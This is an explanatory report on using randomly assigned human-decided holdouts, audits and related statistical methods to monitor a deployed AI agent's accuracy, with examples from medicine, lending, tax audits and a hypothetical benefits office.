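| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from its results before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, but the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors might have relied on the AI to keep them alert and paid less attention when it was off, without forgetting how to spot an adenoma.

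The Norwegian result does not rule out a lasting loss either. For the experienced doctors, it is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. For the less experienced doctors, an average of 17 months passed between the first and last phases, so ordinary learning could have masked some loss of skill.

Other evidence is limited. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who learned with AI later did better colonoscopies by themselves, but it covered only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

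These doctors all kept doing colonoscopies, so the research can't show what happens to people who almost stop doing a task. Whether caseworkers almost stop deciding files would depend on how the benefits office divides its 385 human-decided files a week. Ten full-time caseworkers would each decide about 38 and stay in practice. If the office spread the files among 400 staff who otherwise supervised the agent, each would decide about one a week. Their skills would be more likely to fade, and the holdout would compare the agent with people who were out of practice.

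### Assign first, and count every file

A computer assigns each application on arrival, so caseworkers can't withhold the ones they would rather not decide by hand. The office should also keep a permanent record of the assignments. In a software team, someone who won't be doing the work could write the tasks before the computer assigns them. That would make the team less flexible, because developers often discover what needs doing while they work.

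Staff can still hand off files after they are assigned. Suppose the human arm receives 1,000 files, of which 100 are hard. Caseworkers get 35% of the hard files and 5% of the others wrong, or 8% overall. The agent gets 25% of hard files and 6% of all files wrong. Now suppose the caseworkers quietly pass half of their hard files to the agent.

| Files the office counts | Human arm's error rate | Gap |
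|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, if caseworkers had decided them all | 8.0% | −2.0 points |
| The 950 that caseworkers decided | 6.6% | −0.6 points |
| All 1,000 assigned to caseworkers, whoever decided them | 7.5% | −1.5 points |

Counting only the files that caseworkers decided makes the caseworkers look better, because they passed their hardest files to the agent. Researchers usually analyse trials by original assignment, as in the last row. This keeps the arms comparable but shrinks the measured gap between them, because the agent decided some of the human arm's files.

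If the office knows that caseworkers decided 95% of their files, it can divide −1.5 by 0.95 to get about −1.6. That is the gap for the kinds of files caseworkers keep, excluding the hard ones they pass on, where the gap is much larger.

Unfinished files are harder to handle because they may have no decision to grade. If caseworkers left 5% of their files undecided, the human arm's true error rate could be anywhere within a 5-point range, which is wider than most changes the office wants to detect. The office should therefore set a deadline after which another unassisted caseworker takes over the file.

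The equipment at the Polish centres switched AI on and off automatically, which stopped doctors from using it on the wrong days. An office could block AI tools on its own computers, but not on caseworkers' phones. In its first experiment, METR had developers record their screens. Recording makes cheating harder, but it may also make people work more carefully than usual. In a permanent holdout, constant recording would be intrusive and could drive staff away.

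### Separate teams or rotation?

A separate team with no access to the agent or its notes would stay in practice and be less likely to start deciding cases the way the agent does. But a small permanent team makes the comparison depend on a few people. If one of ten caseworkers leaves and the replacement is wrong in 20% of cases instead of 8%, the human arm's error rate rises by 1.2 percentage points. If the office lets people volunteer for the team, those who most dislike AI may sign up, and they may not be typical caseworkers.

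The two arms are harder to keep separate when one piece of work affects another. The benefits office could hide the agent's old notes from the human arm, but caseworkers would then lose information about returning applicants. A software company could assign each project entirely to one arm, but it would then have perhaps 20 projects to compare instead of thousands of tasks, and differences between projects could make the agent's effect hard to detect.

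Rotation spreads the work more fairly and makes the results depend less on any one person. It also keeps more staff in practice, which would help if the agent ever had to be switched off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a published letter about the Polish study, recommends scheduled periods of work without AI for this reason. It also suggests that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately.

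The drawback is that people who have been supervising the agent may keep deciding cases the way it does, or be out of practice. The Polish centres alternated between days with and without AI, so doctors had little time to readjust. The benefits office could use six-month rotations and leave each person's first month out of the comparison, which would exclude a sixth of its human-decided data. Nobody knows whether a month is long enough. If Pedersen and colleagues are right that any loss of skill is temporary, a long enough readjustment period should help.

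### Hiding which files count

Caseworkers will always know whether they are working without AI. The Polish researchers also could not hide from doctors whether the AI was in use, because its marks appeared on the screen. But the office can hide which files belong to the comparison if caseworkers also have other work, such as appeals and complicated cases that the agent has passed on. The office could mix the randomly assigned files in with these and label them all the same way. DWP similarly mixes random Universal Credit requests with high-risk ones.

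If caseworkers can't identify the comparison files, they can't take extra care with them or neglect them. But the office needs enough other human work to hide them among, and a fully automated service may have none. Staff should still know that a comparison exists, since a secret one could destroy their trust if they found out. The office could tell them that assessors grade a random selection of their work, but not which files are selected.

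### Testing whether the people have changed

Even with these measures, the caseworkers in the third year may be worse than those in the first. To check, the office can keep a set of old applications with known answers and regularly have caseworkers decide some of them. Li's method for detecting changes in an AI grader, described earlier, uses the same idea.

These files help when both arms' error rates rise by 3 points, which could mean that applications have become harder or that both the caseworkers and the agent have become less accurate. If caseworkers are still wrong in 8% of the old files, harder applications are the more likely explanation. If they are now wrong in 11%, they have probably become less accurate, and the agent may have too. Running the agent on the same files would provide a further check.

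For such a test to reveal a 3-point change, caseworkers would have to decide around 1,570 files in each of two periods, as with the gap. If they decided the same files both times, and the correlation between errors in the two rounds was 0.5, about 790 would be enough. Deciding that many would still take the human arm two weeks, so testing twice a year would use about 8% of its capacity.

The old files could also help reveal whether caseworkers are secretly using AI or have picked up its habits. The office could include some files on which the agent, or a popular chatbot, makes a distinctive mistake that people rarely make, then check whether caseworkers start making it much more often. If they did, that would be a reason to look into working practices, but not proof that any particular person had broken the rules.

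Caseworkers should not know which files are tests, or they may try harder than usual. They may also remember files they have seen before, so the office should leave long intervals between tests or give each file to a different person. When Parliament changes the income limit, some known answers will become wrong. The office should add new files gradually and keep some old ones whose answers have not changed, so that it can compare one year with the next.

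## How large should the holdout be, what does it cost and who bears the cost?

The benefits office sends 2% of its applications to caseworkers, but so far it has had no particular reason to choose 2% over 0.5% or 10%. A larger holdout lets the office detect a decline sooner, but it also costs more in salaries and exposes more applicants to decisions that take longer and may be worse than the agent's.

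### The best size for retraining a risk score

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues worked out the best size for the holdout they propose for retraining a risk score. The total cost is

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

- N is the total number of patients, and n is the number held out.
- k₁ is the average cost per patient in the holdout.
- k₂(n) is the average cost per patient among the rest, whose doctors use a score trained on the n held-out patients.

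"Cost" can mean anything the hospital wants to reduce, such as cases of a disease.

Each patient added to the holdout loses k₁ − k₂(n) by going without a useful score, while the score becomes slightly more accurate for the N − n others. The first few thousand patients improve the score a great deal and later ones very little, so the best size is the point at which the next patient's loss starts to outweigh everybody else's combined gain. The proof assumes that treatment in the holdout doesn't depend on how many patients are in it, and that a score trained on enough data is better than no score.

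How the best size grows with N depends on how fast the score learns. Suppose k₂(n) = b + a/n, where b is the cost with a perfect score and a/n is the cost of the score's remaining errors. If n is small compared with N, the total cost is lowest at about

n = √(aN / (k₁ − b))

The holdout needs to grow with the square root of the population size. A population four times as large needs a holdout only twice as large, so the share held out halves. If the score improves more slowly with more data than this rule assumes, the holdout has to grow faster.

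Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied their method to the pre-eclampsia score, for a region with 80,000 pregnancies a year that retrains the score every five years, so N is 400,000. They looked for the holdout size that minimizes the expected number of women who develop pre-eclampsia. The best size was 10,271 women, or 2.6% (90% interval 8,103 to 12,438), with about 8,172 expected cases among all 400,000. A second method, which assumes less about how the score improves with more data, gave a holdout of 13,313 and 8,164 cases. The second holdout is 30% larger, but the expected cases differ by only 0.1%, because they change little near the minimum. The researchers advise erring towards a larger holdout, since cases can rise much faster when the holdout is too small than when it is too large. They did not have the score's original data and used synthetic data to estimate how fast the score improves,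 so a hospital should not adopt these numbers directly.

The paper gives two estimates of the risk without the score, 2.2% and 2.35%. Based on those estimates, the women in the holdout would have 17 to 32 more cases in total than if their doctors had used the score. Using the score with a holdout would prevent roughly 630 to 1,230 cases compared with having no score at all.

This holdout would be poor at detecting a loss of benefit from the score. The score lowers a woman's risk by only 0.16 to 0.32 percentage points, so even if it stopped helping altogether, comparing one five-year holdout with the next would miss the change at least two times in three. An organisation therefore can't use the best holdout size for retraining to work out how many tasks it needs for monitoring.

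### A simple model for monitoring

A monitoring holdout saves money by shortening the time a faulty system keeps making extra mistakes. The model below is deliberately simple and does not come from the literature.

Suppose an organisation has N tasks a year and sends a share f of them to people, at an extra cost of c per task. That costs cfN a year. The AI system gets worse m times a year, each time raising its error rate by d, and every extra error costs L. To detect the change, the organisation needs n human-decided tasks, a number that comes from the sample-size formula for drift. While people decide those n tasks, about n/f tasks arrive in all, and the decline spoils about dn/f of them. The yearly cost is therefore

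cfN + mLdn/f

The first term rises with f and the second falls. Their sum is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

f = √(mLdn / (cN))

In this example, an AI system handles 1,000,000 tasks a year, and having a person decide a task costs an extra $20. The system's accuracy falls by 5 percentage points once a year, and each extra error costs $200. Detecting that decline takes 566 human-decided tasks. The holdout share with the lowest total cost is then about 1.7%, or about 16,800 tasks a year, which reaches 566 tasks in 12 days. The human decisions and the extra errors made before detection each cost about $336,000 a year, for a total of about $673,000. The benefits office's 2% share would cost only about $10,000 a year more.

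The holdout is worth that money only if nothing else would reveal the decline quickly. A 5-point decline costs an average of $10 per task, or $10 million if it lasts a year. But if complaints from applicants would expose it within three and a half weeks, the organisation would lose less by waiting for them than by paying for the holdout.

Monitoring is harder to justify for small declines. Detecting a 1-point decline takes about 14,100 human-decided tasks, which raises the best holdout share to 3.8% and the total cost to $1.5 million. Leaving the decline uncorrected for a year would cost $2 million, so the holdout still saves about $0.5 million. For a decline of less than about 0.8 points, the holdout would cost more than a year of the extra errors.

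The model leaves out the wait for grading. A three-month wait would add $2.5 million to the cost of a 5-point decline, whatever the value of f. The model also leaves out false alarms and the cost of keeping a team trained. If people have to grade the files, their pay belongs in c.

L is hard to estimate because it includes more than money. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), which draws on experience at the travel site Booking.com, gives damage to a company's reputation as an example of something hard to measure. But the best share depends on the square root of L, which reduces the effect of errors in the estimate. An organisation that overestimates L by a factor of four will choose a share twice as large as it should, and its total cost will be 25% above the minimum.

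### When AI becomes much cheaper or much better

The extra cost c is the extra pay plus the cost of the extra errors. Suppose a caseworker's decision costs $21 and the agent's costs $5, a difference of $16. Suppose also that caseworkers' error rate is 2 percentage points higher than the agent's, which adds $4 per task at $200 per error. The table changes one assumption at a time from that starting point.

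| Situation | Extra cost per task | Best share | Time to collect 566 tasks | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $20 | 1.7% | 12 days | $673,000 |
| The agent costs nothing to run | $25 | 1.5% | 14 days | $752,000 |
| Caseworkers' error rate is 9 points higher than the agent's | $34 | 1.3% | 16 days | $877,000 |
| Each task takes a person a day | $500 | 0.3% | 2 months | $3.4 million |
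| Ten times as many tasks | $20 | 0.5% | 4 days | $2.1 million |
| Only 10,000 tasks a year | $20 | 17% | 4 months | $67,000 |

A fall in the price of AI alone makes little difference to the best share, because the extra cost of a human decision (c) can never exceed the full cost of that decision. The share falls much further when AI takes over work that people do slowly, such as a day of programming. But mistakes in such work probably also cost more than $200, and if the cost of a mistake (L) rises in proportion to c, the best share stays at 1.7%.

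Cheap AI may also lead an organisation to process far more tasks. The best share to assign to people then falls, but the number they decide still rises with the square root of the total. A small organisation with 10,000 tasks a year would have to give one in six to people and would still wait four months to detect a 5-point decline.

When the AI system makes fewer mistakes than people, the best holdout share levels off as the stakes rise, because a higher L makes both a hidden decline and the human arm's extra mistakes more expensive. Once L is so large that pay hardly matters, L cancels out of the formula. In this example, the best share then never exceeds 3.8% if people's error rate is 2 percentage points higher than the AI system's, or 1.8% if it is 9 points higher. If people make fewer mistakes than the AI system and the stakes are high, the formula no longer applies, and the organisation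 should ask why it automated the work.

### What lenders and payment firms have paid for random exceptions

The closest real-world evidence on cost comes from firms that make random exceptions to automated refusals. A lender approves a few applicants it would normally reject, or a payment firm allows a few payments it would normally block, to see what happens. These exceptions address the same problem of selective labels as a human-decided holdout, and the firm can measure their cost. They differ in that the firm usually reverses the refusal without asking a person to decide the case.

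The payments company Stripe uses a model that scores card payments for fraud risk. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk by Manapat, describes a simple policy of blocking every payment that scores above 50 except for a random 5%. In his invented example, 100,000 payments out of a million score above 50. The firm lets 5,000 of them through and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, so the whole 100,000 probably included about 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds scored below 50, so the model catches about 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%. If the firm blocked every payment above 50, it would know only about the 10,000 frauds it missed.

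Letting obvious fraud through is expensive, and the firm learns little from it. Manapat therefore recommends making more exceptions for payments that score just above 50 and almost none for those near 100. He compares this to spending a budget, and imagines a risk team allowing $10,000 of deliberate fraud a month. The analyst then weights each exception by one divided by its chance of getting through. When Stripe tracked the model's accuracy over a moving 90-day window, the estimates jumped whenever a payment with a 1-in-10,000 chance of getting through entered or left the window, because it counted as 10,000 payments.

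The benefits office could vary its shares in the same way, for example by sending caseworkers 2% of routine applications but only 0.5% of urgent ones. Fewer people in urgent need would have to wait, but each urgent file in the holdout would count four times as much as a routine one, which would make the estimate of the overall gap noisier.

Random approvals can be costly when most of the rejected applicants are bad risks. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) studied small loans that the company Monedo made in Spain. Monedo approved 1,967 applications at random, and 66% of those borrowers fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of those it had accepted normally. The paper assumes an average loan of $375, interest of about 17% and a loss of half the amount due when a borrower defaults. If Monedo would have accepted 30% of the random group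 anyway, the other 1,377 loans lost about $106 each, or about $145,000 in total.

That money paid for a test of how well the lender's scoring methods worked on all applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues used the test to check a new way of evaluating scores. They estimate that the new method would raise profit by about $29 per loan by helping a lender choose how many applicants to accept. At that rate, the extra profit would cover the cost of the random approvals after about 5,000 loans. Borrowers bore a cost too, since some of those who fell behind would have owed Monedo nothing if it had rejected them as usual.

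A lender can limit the damage from random approvals by keeping the loans small. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with a digital lender in Nigeria that approved a random 4% of new applicants whatever their credit score, unless a fraud check flagged them. It offered first loans of about $3 to $36. After an average of three months, approval had improved applicants' subjective well-being by 0.28 standard deviations, and the researchers could rule out large effects on income in either direction. These results cover only the short term, and 23% of the borrowers surveyed defaulted at least once.

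Exceptions can even be profitable if they involve only borderline cases. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2007) describes a South African experiment in which loan officers rejected applicants and then marked some of them as near misses. A computer randomly selected some of the near misses for approval, and the officers approved 53% of those selected. Borrowers fully repaid 71.5% of the resulting 172 loans, compared with 76.4% of ordinary ones. The extra loans still appear to have made money, helped by interest of about 200% a year. However, the experiment provides no repayment data on the applicants whom officers considered hopeless, or on the selected near misses whom they still refused to approve.

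In a simulation of debt collection, *JUBILEE* (2026) found that making 8% of decisions at random lowered the system's expected score across all decisions by about 0.5%, or $1.41 to $1.66 per decision. That score is the system's own measure of success, and the researchers did not test the effect on the cash finally collected.

Insurers need exceptions in the other direction, because they learn about fraud only from the claims they investigate. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that an insurer that always investigates the most suspicious claims can learn the wrong signs of fraud. It recommends choosing claims by a lottery weighted toward the more suspicious ones. Honest customers then bear part of the cost, because some of them are investigated when they otherwise would not have been.

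### Is it fair to the people in the holdout?

Most of the lenders' exceptions gave people something they had asked for, whereas people in a holdout may get worse service than everyone else. If caseworkers in the benefits office are wrong in 8% of cases and the agent in 6%, the 20,000 applicants in the human arm receive about 400 more wrong decisions a year than the agent would have given them. They may also wait much longer for an answer.

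Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that having no holdout can be worse, because an inaccurate score then harms the whole population. Under their assumptions, total harm grows at least in proportion to the population if a hospital never updates its score, or retrains it on patients whose treatment the score has already influenced. Harm grows more slowly with a well-chosen holdout and frequent enough updates. The same argument applies to monitoring. If the office's agent gets 3 points worse, it makes about 565 more wrong decisions a week, so a holdout that detects one such decline a year a week sooner prevents more mistakes than it causes.

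This is a good argument for having a holdout, but it doesn't remove the unfairness. The 400 mistakes happen every year to people who did not choose the risk, while the decline may never come. The argument also depends on somebody acting on the alarm. If the office lacks the staff to investigate, the people in the human arm bear the risk without any benefit to anyone.

Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, argue that a holdout is justified because a risk score will get worse without one. The usual defence of clinical trials, that doctors may assign treatments at random because they don't know which is better (a state called equipoise), doesn't apply to holdouts. If a risk score has been shown to help patients, there is no equipoise, and if it doesn't help, there is no reason to use it.

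Monitoring is a partial exception, because old evidence about an AI system goes out of date and an office may not know whether its agent still does better than people. But if the holdout keeps showing that the agent is much better, the office does know, and people in the human arm lose the most. The office should then shrink the human arm, in line with the formula, or look for a different check. If the agent turns out to be worse, the people in the holdout are better off, and the office has to justify using the agent to decide the other 98% of cases.

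Some situations rule out a holdout altogether. In the terms of the formula, k₁ is infinite when it is unacceptable for even one person to go without the score. Chislett and colleagues compare two scores that advise clinicians:

- SPARRA estimates the risk that a patient in Scotland will need an emergency hospital admission within a year. Family doctors treat it as one consideration among many and have time to act. Withholding it would probably do little immediate harm, so a holdout could be acceptable.
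- The Epic Sepsis Model recalculates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff. Treatment can be urgent, and the patients may be too ill to give meaningful consent. Withholding these alerts would be "a gross violation of widely accepted clinical research ethics", even with consent.

A holdout is often hardest to defend where monitoring is most needed, because decisions that are dangerous to make without a score are usually also dangerous to make with an inaccurate one.

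In some work, an organisation can avoid much of the harm. After a caseworker has recorded a decision, the agent could decide the same application, and a senior assessor could settle any disagreement before the applicant heard the outcome. The comparison would still use the caseworker's original decision, and the caseworker would never see the agent's. If caseworkers had an error rate of 8% and the agent 6%, there would be at most about 2,800 disagreements a year. The review would catch most of the caseworkers' extra mistakes, but not those the agent also made, and applicants would still have to wait. This works for benefits because assessors can judge a decision from the file, which is not possible for bail.

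### Consent, equal treatment and the law

If the office filled its human arm with volunteers and sent everyone else's cases to the agent, the two arms would no longer have the same case mix, because people who volunteer differ from those who don't. Chislett and colleagues add that groups who volunteer more often would bear more of the harm, and that staff might pressure people to take part.

The office could instead ask all applicants whether they would accept either kind of decision, then randomly assign only those who agreed. The comparison would be fair, but it would cover only those applicants. If self-employed people tended to refuse, the office would learn little about how well the agent handled their cases.

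Organisations often randomize without asking the people affected. Karlan and Zinman report that the South African lender did not tell applicants that its decisions were partly random. The Nigerian lender ran randomized experiments as a normal part of its business. The researchers asked for consent to their survey, and a university ethics committee approved the study.

Chislett and colleagues accept that an unbiased holdout generally can't depend on individual consent, and consider this defensible if the risk of harm is low enough. But they warn that it could damage trust, since patients would reasonably expect their doctor to use a score if one were available. The benefits office could at least tell the public that it assigns some applications to caseworkers at random, and explain why.

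Under random assignment, two people with identical circumstances may receive different answers on the same day, even though every applicant has the same chance of a human decision. Assigning whole hospitals or districts avoids this within each place, but Chislett and colleagues point out that it creates a postcode lottery between places. It also makes the comparison much weaker. If the benefits office had 50 districts and held out one, it would have its 2%, but it couldn't distinguish the effect of the agent from the peculiarities of that district.

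The law depends on the country and the kind of decision. In the UK, according to Chislett and colleagues, hospitals do not necessarily need consent to train a prediction model on patients' health records, and doctors do not need consent to use such a model in a patient's care. Patients can refuse to let researchers use their records. These rules do not establish whether a hospital may withhold a model's score at random.

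When a system decides alone, the AI arm may raise more legal questions than the human arm. EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. An applicant who uses that right to request a human decision should get one, but the office must leave that application out of the human arm because it was not randomly assigned to a caseworker.

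## When would another check do the job better?

An organisation that can't justify a human-decided holdout can monitor its AI system in other ways, some of which detect a decline sooner for the same money. To compare them, suppose the benefits office spends equal staff time on each. In a typical week of the holdout, caseworkers decide 385 files, and assessors grade those files and 385 that the agent decided. If deciding a file takes as long as grading one, the holdout takes 1,155 equal tasks a week.

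Suppose the agent's error rate rises from 6% to 9% while the caseworkers' rate stays at 8%. The table shows roughly how long the office would need for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The first three rows assume a year of earlier data, and all of them leave out the wait before grading.

| Check | Time to detect the rise | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human-decided holdout | Nearly 4 weeks | Some applicants get slower or worse decisions |
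| Random audit of the agent's work | Under a week | Can't separate a worse agent from harder cases |
| Shadow decisions by caseworkers | Under a week | Can't show what a decision nobody acted on would have led to |
| Arm that keeps the previous model | About 2 weeks | Misses flaws that both versions share |
| Frozen set of old files | On the day of an update | Contains no new kinds of case |
| Staggered introduction across offices | Depends on the number of offices | Ends when the last office adopts the agent |

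The holdout took only two weeks in the earlier estimate because assessors there graded far more of the agent's files than of the caseworkers'.

### How well do people find errors in AI work?

A random audit is fast because all the staff time goes into grading the agent's files. It is also better for detecting rare sabotage, where one recognised case may be enough, and it exposes no applicant to a worse decision. But it depends on how well assessors can recognise errors in finished work.

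In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the answers themselves and planted the errors. Workers caught 82% of errors such as confused digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught just 31% of errors they could spot only by applying the task's rules, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. The chance of a bonus made no real difference, but workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

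The benefits office's trained assessors might do better than the crowdworkers. However, misapplying a rule is the kind of mistake the office's agent is likely to make. Everyone in the experiment saw a supposed AI answer, so we can't tell from it whether seeing the answer made people worse at the task.

Other experiments suggest that it can. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, participants classified samples of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice about one type of sample. People with the advice got 32% to 35% of those samples wrong, compared with 4% for people without it. On the opposite type, where the advice was right, people with it got 3% to 5% wrong, compared with 13% for people without it.

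Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the last 40 mammograms, so these figures may not apply to a real product with a different error rate.

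People catch many errors in some settings. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to find, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that people's tendency to rely too much on automated answers seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable they are.

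The benefits office could have assessors record their own answer before they see the agent's. This would take longer than checking the agent's answer, but the agent could not influence their first judgment. Assessors might still revise their answer afterwards, so the office should keep both versions. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged criminal defendants and received support from a supposed AI either before or after making their judgment. Incorrect support affected their judgments.

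An audit can detect a rise in errors even if assessors miss most of them. If assessors recognised only 31% of the agent's mistakes, a rise in its error rate from 6% to 9% would look like a rise from 1.9% to 2.8%. The office would need about two weeks to detect it instead of less than one. But the audit would not detect a new kind of mistake that assessors don't recognise at all.

The office should also avoid auditing only when software detects something unusual. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, points out that a shift in a model's predictions can be detected without anyone grading them, but doesn't show that the model has got worse. Ginart and colleagues prove that asking experts for answers only after software gives a warning can't provide a useful worst-case guarantee, whichever software is used.

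### What tax agencies have learned from random audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) mostly audits returns that look suspicious, and those audits can't show how much everyone else underpays. Its National Research Program therefore audits a random sample of individual tax returns. Taxpayers, not an AI system, prepare these returns, but the programme shows what happens to random audits over two decades.

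Even professional examiners miss a great deal. The Government Accountability Office's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that examiners' findings implied individuals underreported $145 billion of tax a year in 2014–2016. The IRS raised this to $278 billion to allow for what examiners had missed, by comparing examiners and estimating what a hypothetical best examiner would have found. The adjusted figure will still be too low if all examiners overlook the same scheme, and it may be too high if some see underreporting where there is none.

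In a pilot, two groups of examiners independently reviewed the same returns from people with incomes above $30 million and generally identified different possible problems. IRS officials told GAO that they can't test the adjustment in the field because they can't audit the same taxpayer twice.

The benefits office can have two assessors grade the same files. Suppose the first finds 60 errors, the second finds 50, and 40 of these were found by both. The second assessor therefore found two-thirds of the errors that the first one found. If the second also found two-thirds of all errors, there are about 75 in total, and the two assessors together found 70 of them. The real total is probably higher, because an error that is hard for one assessor to see is usually hard for the other.

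The programme is also slow. The IRS published its estimate for 2014–2016 in October 2022, six years after the last year it covered. It then projected the estimate to 2020 and 2021 by assuming that people's compliance had not changed. That assumption is reasonable for a budget forecast, but it means the projection can't reveal drift.

Random audits are easy to cut, too. The IRS's annual sample fell from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to 12,800 for 2006, when the agency switched to three-year estimates, which let it audit fewer returns a year without losing statistical confidence. The sample fell again, from about 14,200 for 2015 to 3,400 for 2016, and was 4,000 for 2021, a reduction the IRS attributes to declining resources. For a simple random sample, going from 14,200 returns to 4,000 nearly doubles the margin of error. Before 2001, the last detailed study dated from the late 1980s, according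 to GAO's *Tax Administration*, so the IRS was working with outdated information.

The IRS has continued to cut staff. The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026) reports that the agency lost about 27% of its examination and collection staff between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years and started about 30% fewer audits of individuals. An organisation with a holdout would be similarly tempted to save money on a check that produces only information.

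### Correcting machine grades with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference, the method of correcting an AI grader's average with a small random sample of human grades, can make an audit cheaper. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this estimator for an average:

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ)

- N is the number of files that only the AI model grades, and f(X̃ᵢ) is its grade for each one.
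- n is the number of files that people grade as well.
- f(Xᵢ) is the AI model's grade for one of those n files, and Yᵢ is the human grade.

Here, a grade is 1 if the decision is wrong and 0 if it is right. The first term is the error rate according to the AI model, and the second is the amount by which the model overstates it. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(σ²(f − Y)/n + σ²(f)/N)

where σ² is the variance of the quantity in brackets. When N is very large, almost all of the uncertainty comes from disagreements between the AI model and the people.

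Suppose, as before, that the AI grader marks 7% of the agent's 18,850 weekly decisions as wrong, and assessors grade a random 400 of them. The assessors find 36 errors. The AI grader finds 24 of those, misses 12 and marks 4 correct decisions as wrong.

| Grades the office uses | Estimated error rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 400 human grades | 9% | ±2.8 points |
| 18,850 AI grades, treated as true | 7% | ±0.4 points |
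| Both, with the correction | 9% | ±2.0 points |

The corrected estimate is as precise as one from about 800 human grades. The estimate in the second row has by far the smallest margin but is probably wrong, because the margin doesn't account for the grader's bias. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns of the same mistake in planning a study. Researchers who treat machine labels as real ones overestimate their chance of detecting an effect and collect too few human labels.

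The method needs the human-graded files to be a random sample from the same population as the rest. If the AI grader changes in June, the office can't correct the grader's June grades with human grades from May. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the predictions must also be independent of the data used for the estimate, so engineers must not tune the grader on the same 400 files. The human grades must also be correct. If assessors miss half of the agent's errors, the method will produce a precise estimate that is only half the true error rate.

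A bad AI grader saves little or nothing. If it disagreed with assessors on 12% of files instead of 4%, the margin would be 3.4 points, which is wider than with the human grades alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the AI grades by a weight estimated from the data. A weight of zero leaves only the human grades, and a weight of one gives the original method. The tuned version is "essentially never worse" than either.

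How much an office could reduce its human grading depends on the work. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all omissions. If a grader caught 71% of the agent's errors and raised no false alarms, the benefits office could reduce its human grading by about 69%. That figure is a best case, because Litvak did not measure false alarms.

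*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) reported a much less encouraging result. Three AI reviewers examined changes to the instruction files that developers write for AI agents, and reproduced between 1.3% and 3.9% of the 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised. A grader that caught 4% of errors would save less than 4% of the human grades, even if it raised no false alarms. Many of the human concerns were about missing content or whether a rule was justified, whereas a benefits decision has clearer right answers. An office should therefore test its own grader on a few hundred files before cutting assessors' hours.

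Recent research has applied prediction-powered inference to language models, mostly to evaluate or rank them. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of this work assumes that earlier results don't influence which tasks or models people compare next. An office that sends assessors more files from a district after a bad week breaks that assumption. The paper's method allows earlier results to guide such choices when ranking models, and other methods allow them to guide which items people label.

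Zhang and colleagues' method for monitoring a deployed model needs at least one new human label at every step. In a test with increasingly noisy images, the error rate crossed the permitted limit at around step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method that used only true labels raised one at about step 800. A method that used no true labels never raised an alarm during the test. These tests generally allowed a false-alarm risk of up to 25%, so an office that wanted 5% would have to wait longer for an alarm.

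### Why it helps when both decide the same file

The office could have caseworkers secretly decide some of the files that the agent has already decided, without seeing its answer. Suppose they do this for 1,000 files with yes-or-no answers:

| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker right | 890 | 30 |
| Caseworker wrong | 50 | 30 |

If the two agree on a file, they are both right or both wrong, so that file does not affect the gap. The gap is (30 − 50)/1,000, or −2 percentage points, and assessors need to grade only the 80 disagreements to find it.

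Let b be the share of files on which only the agent is wrong, c the share on which only the caseworker is wrong and d the gap. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap, the office needs about

n ≈ 7.85 × (b + c − d²) / d²

Pairing requires about 1,560 files, of which assessors grade about 125. With separate arms of equal size, caseworkers would have to decide about 2,550 files and assessors grade 5,100. In total, pairing takes about 1,690 decisions and grades instead of 7,650.

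Part of the saving comes from hard files that the agent and the caseworkers both get wrong, because those errors cancel out. If they made mistakes on unrelated files, pairing would no longer reduce the number of files caseworkers had to decide, but assessors would still have much less to grade.

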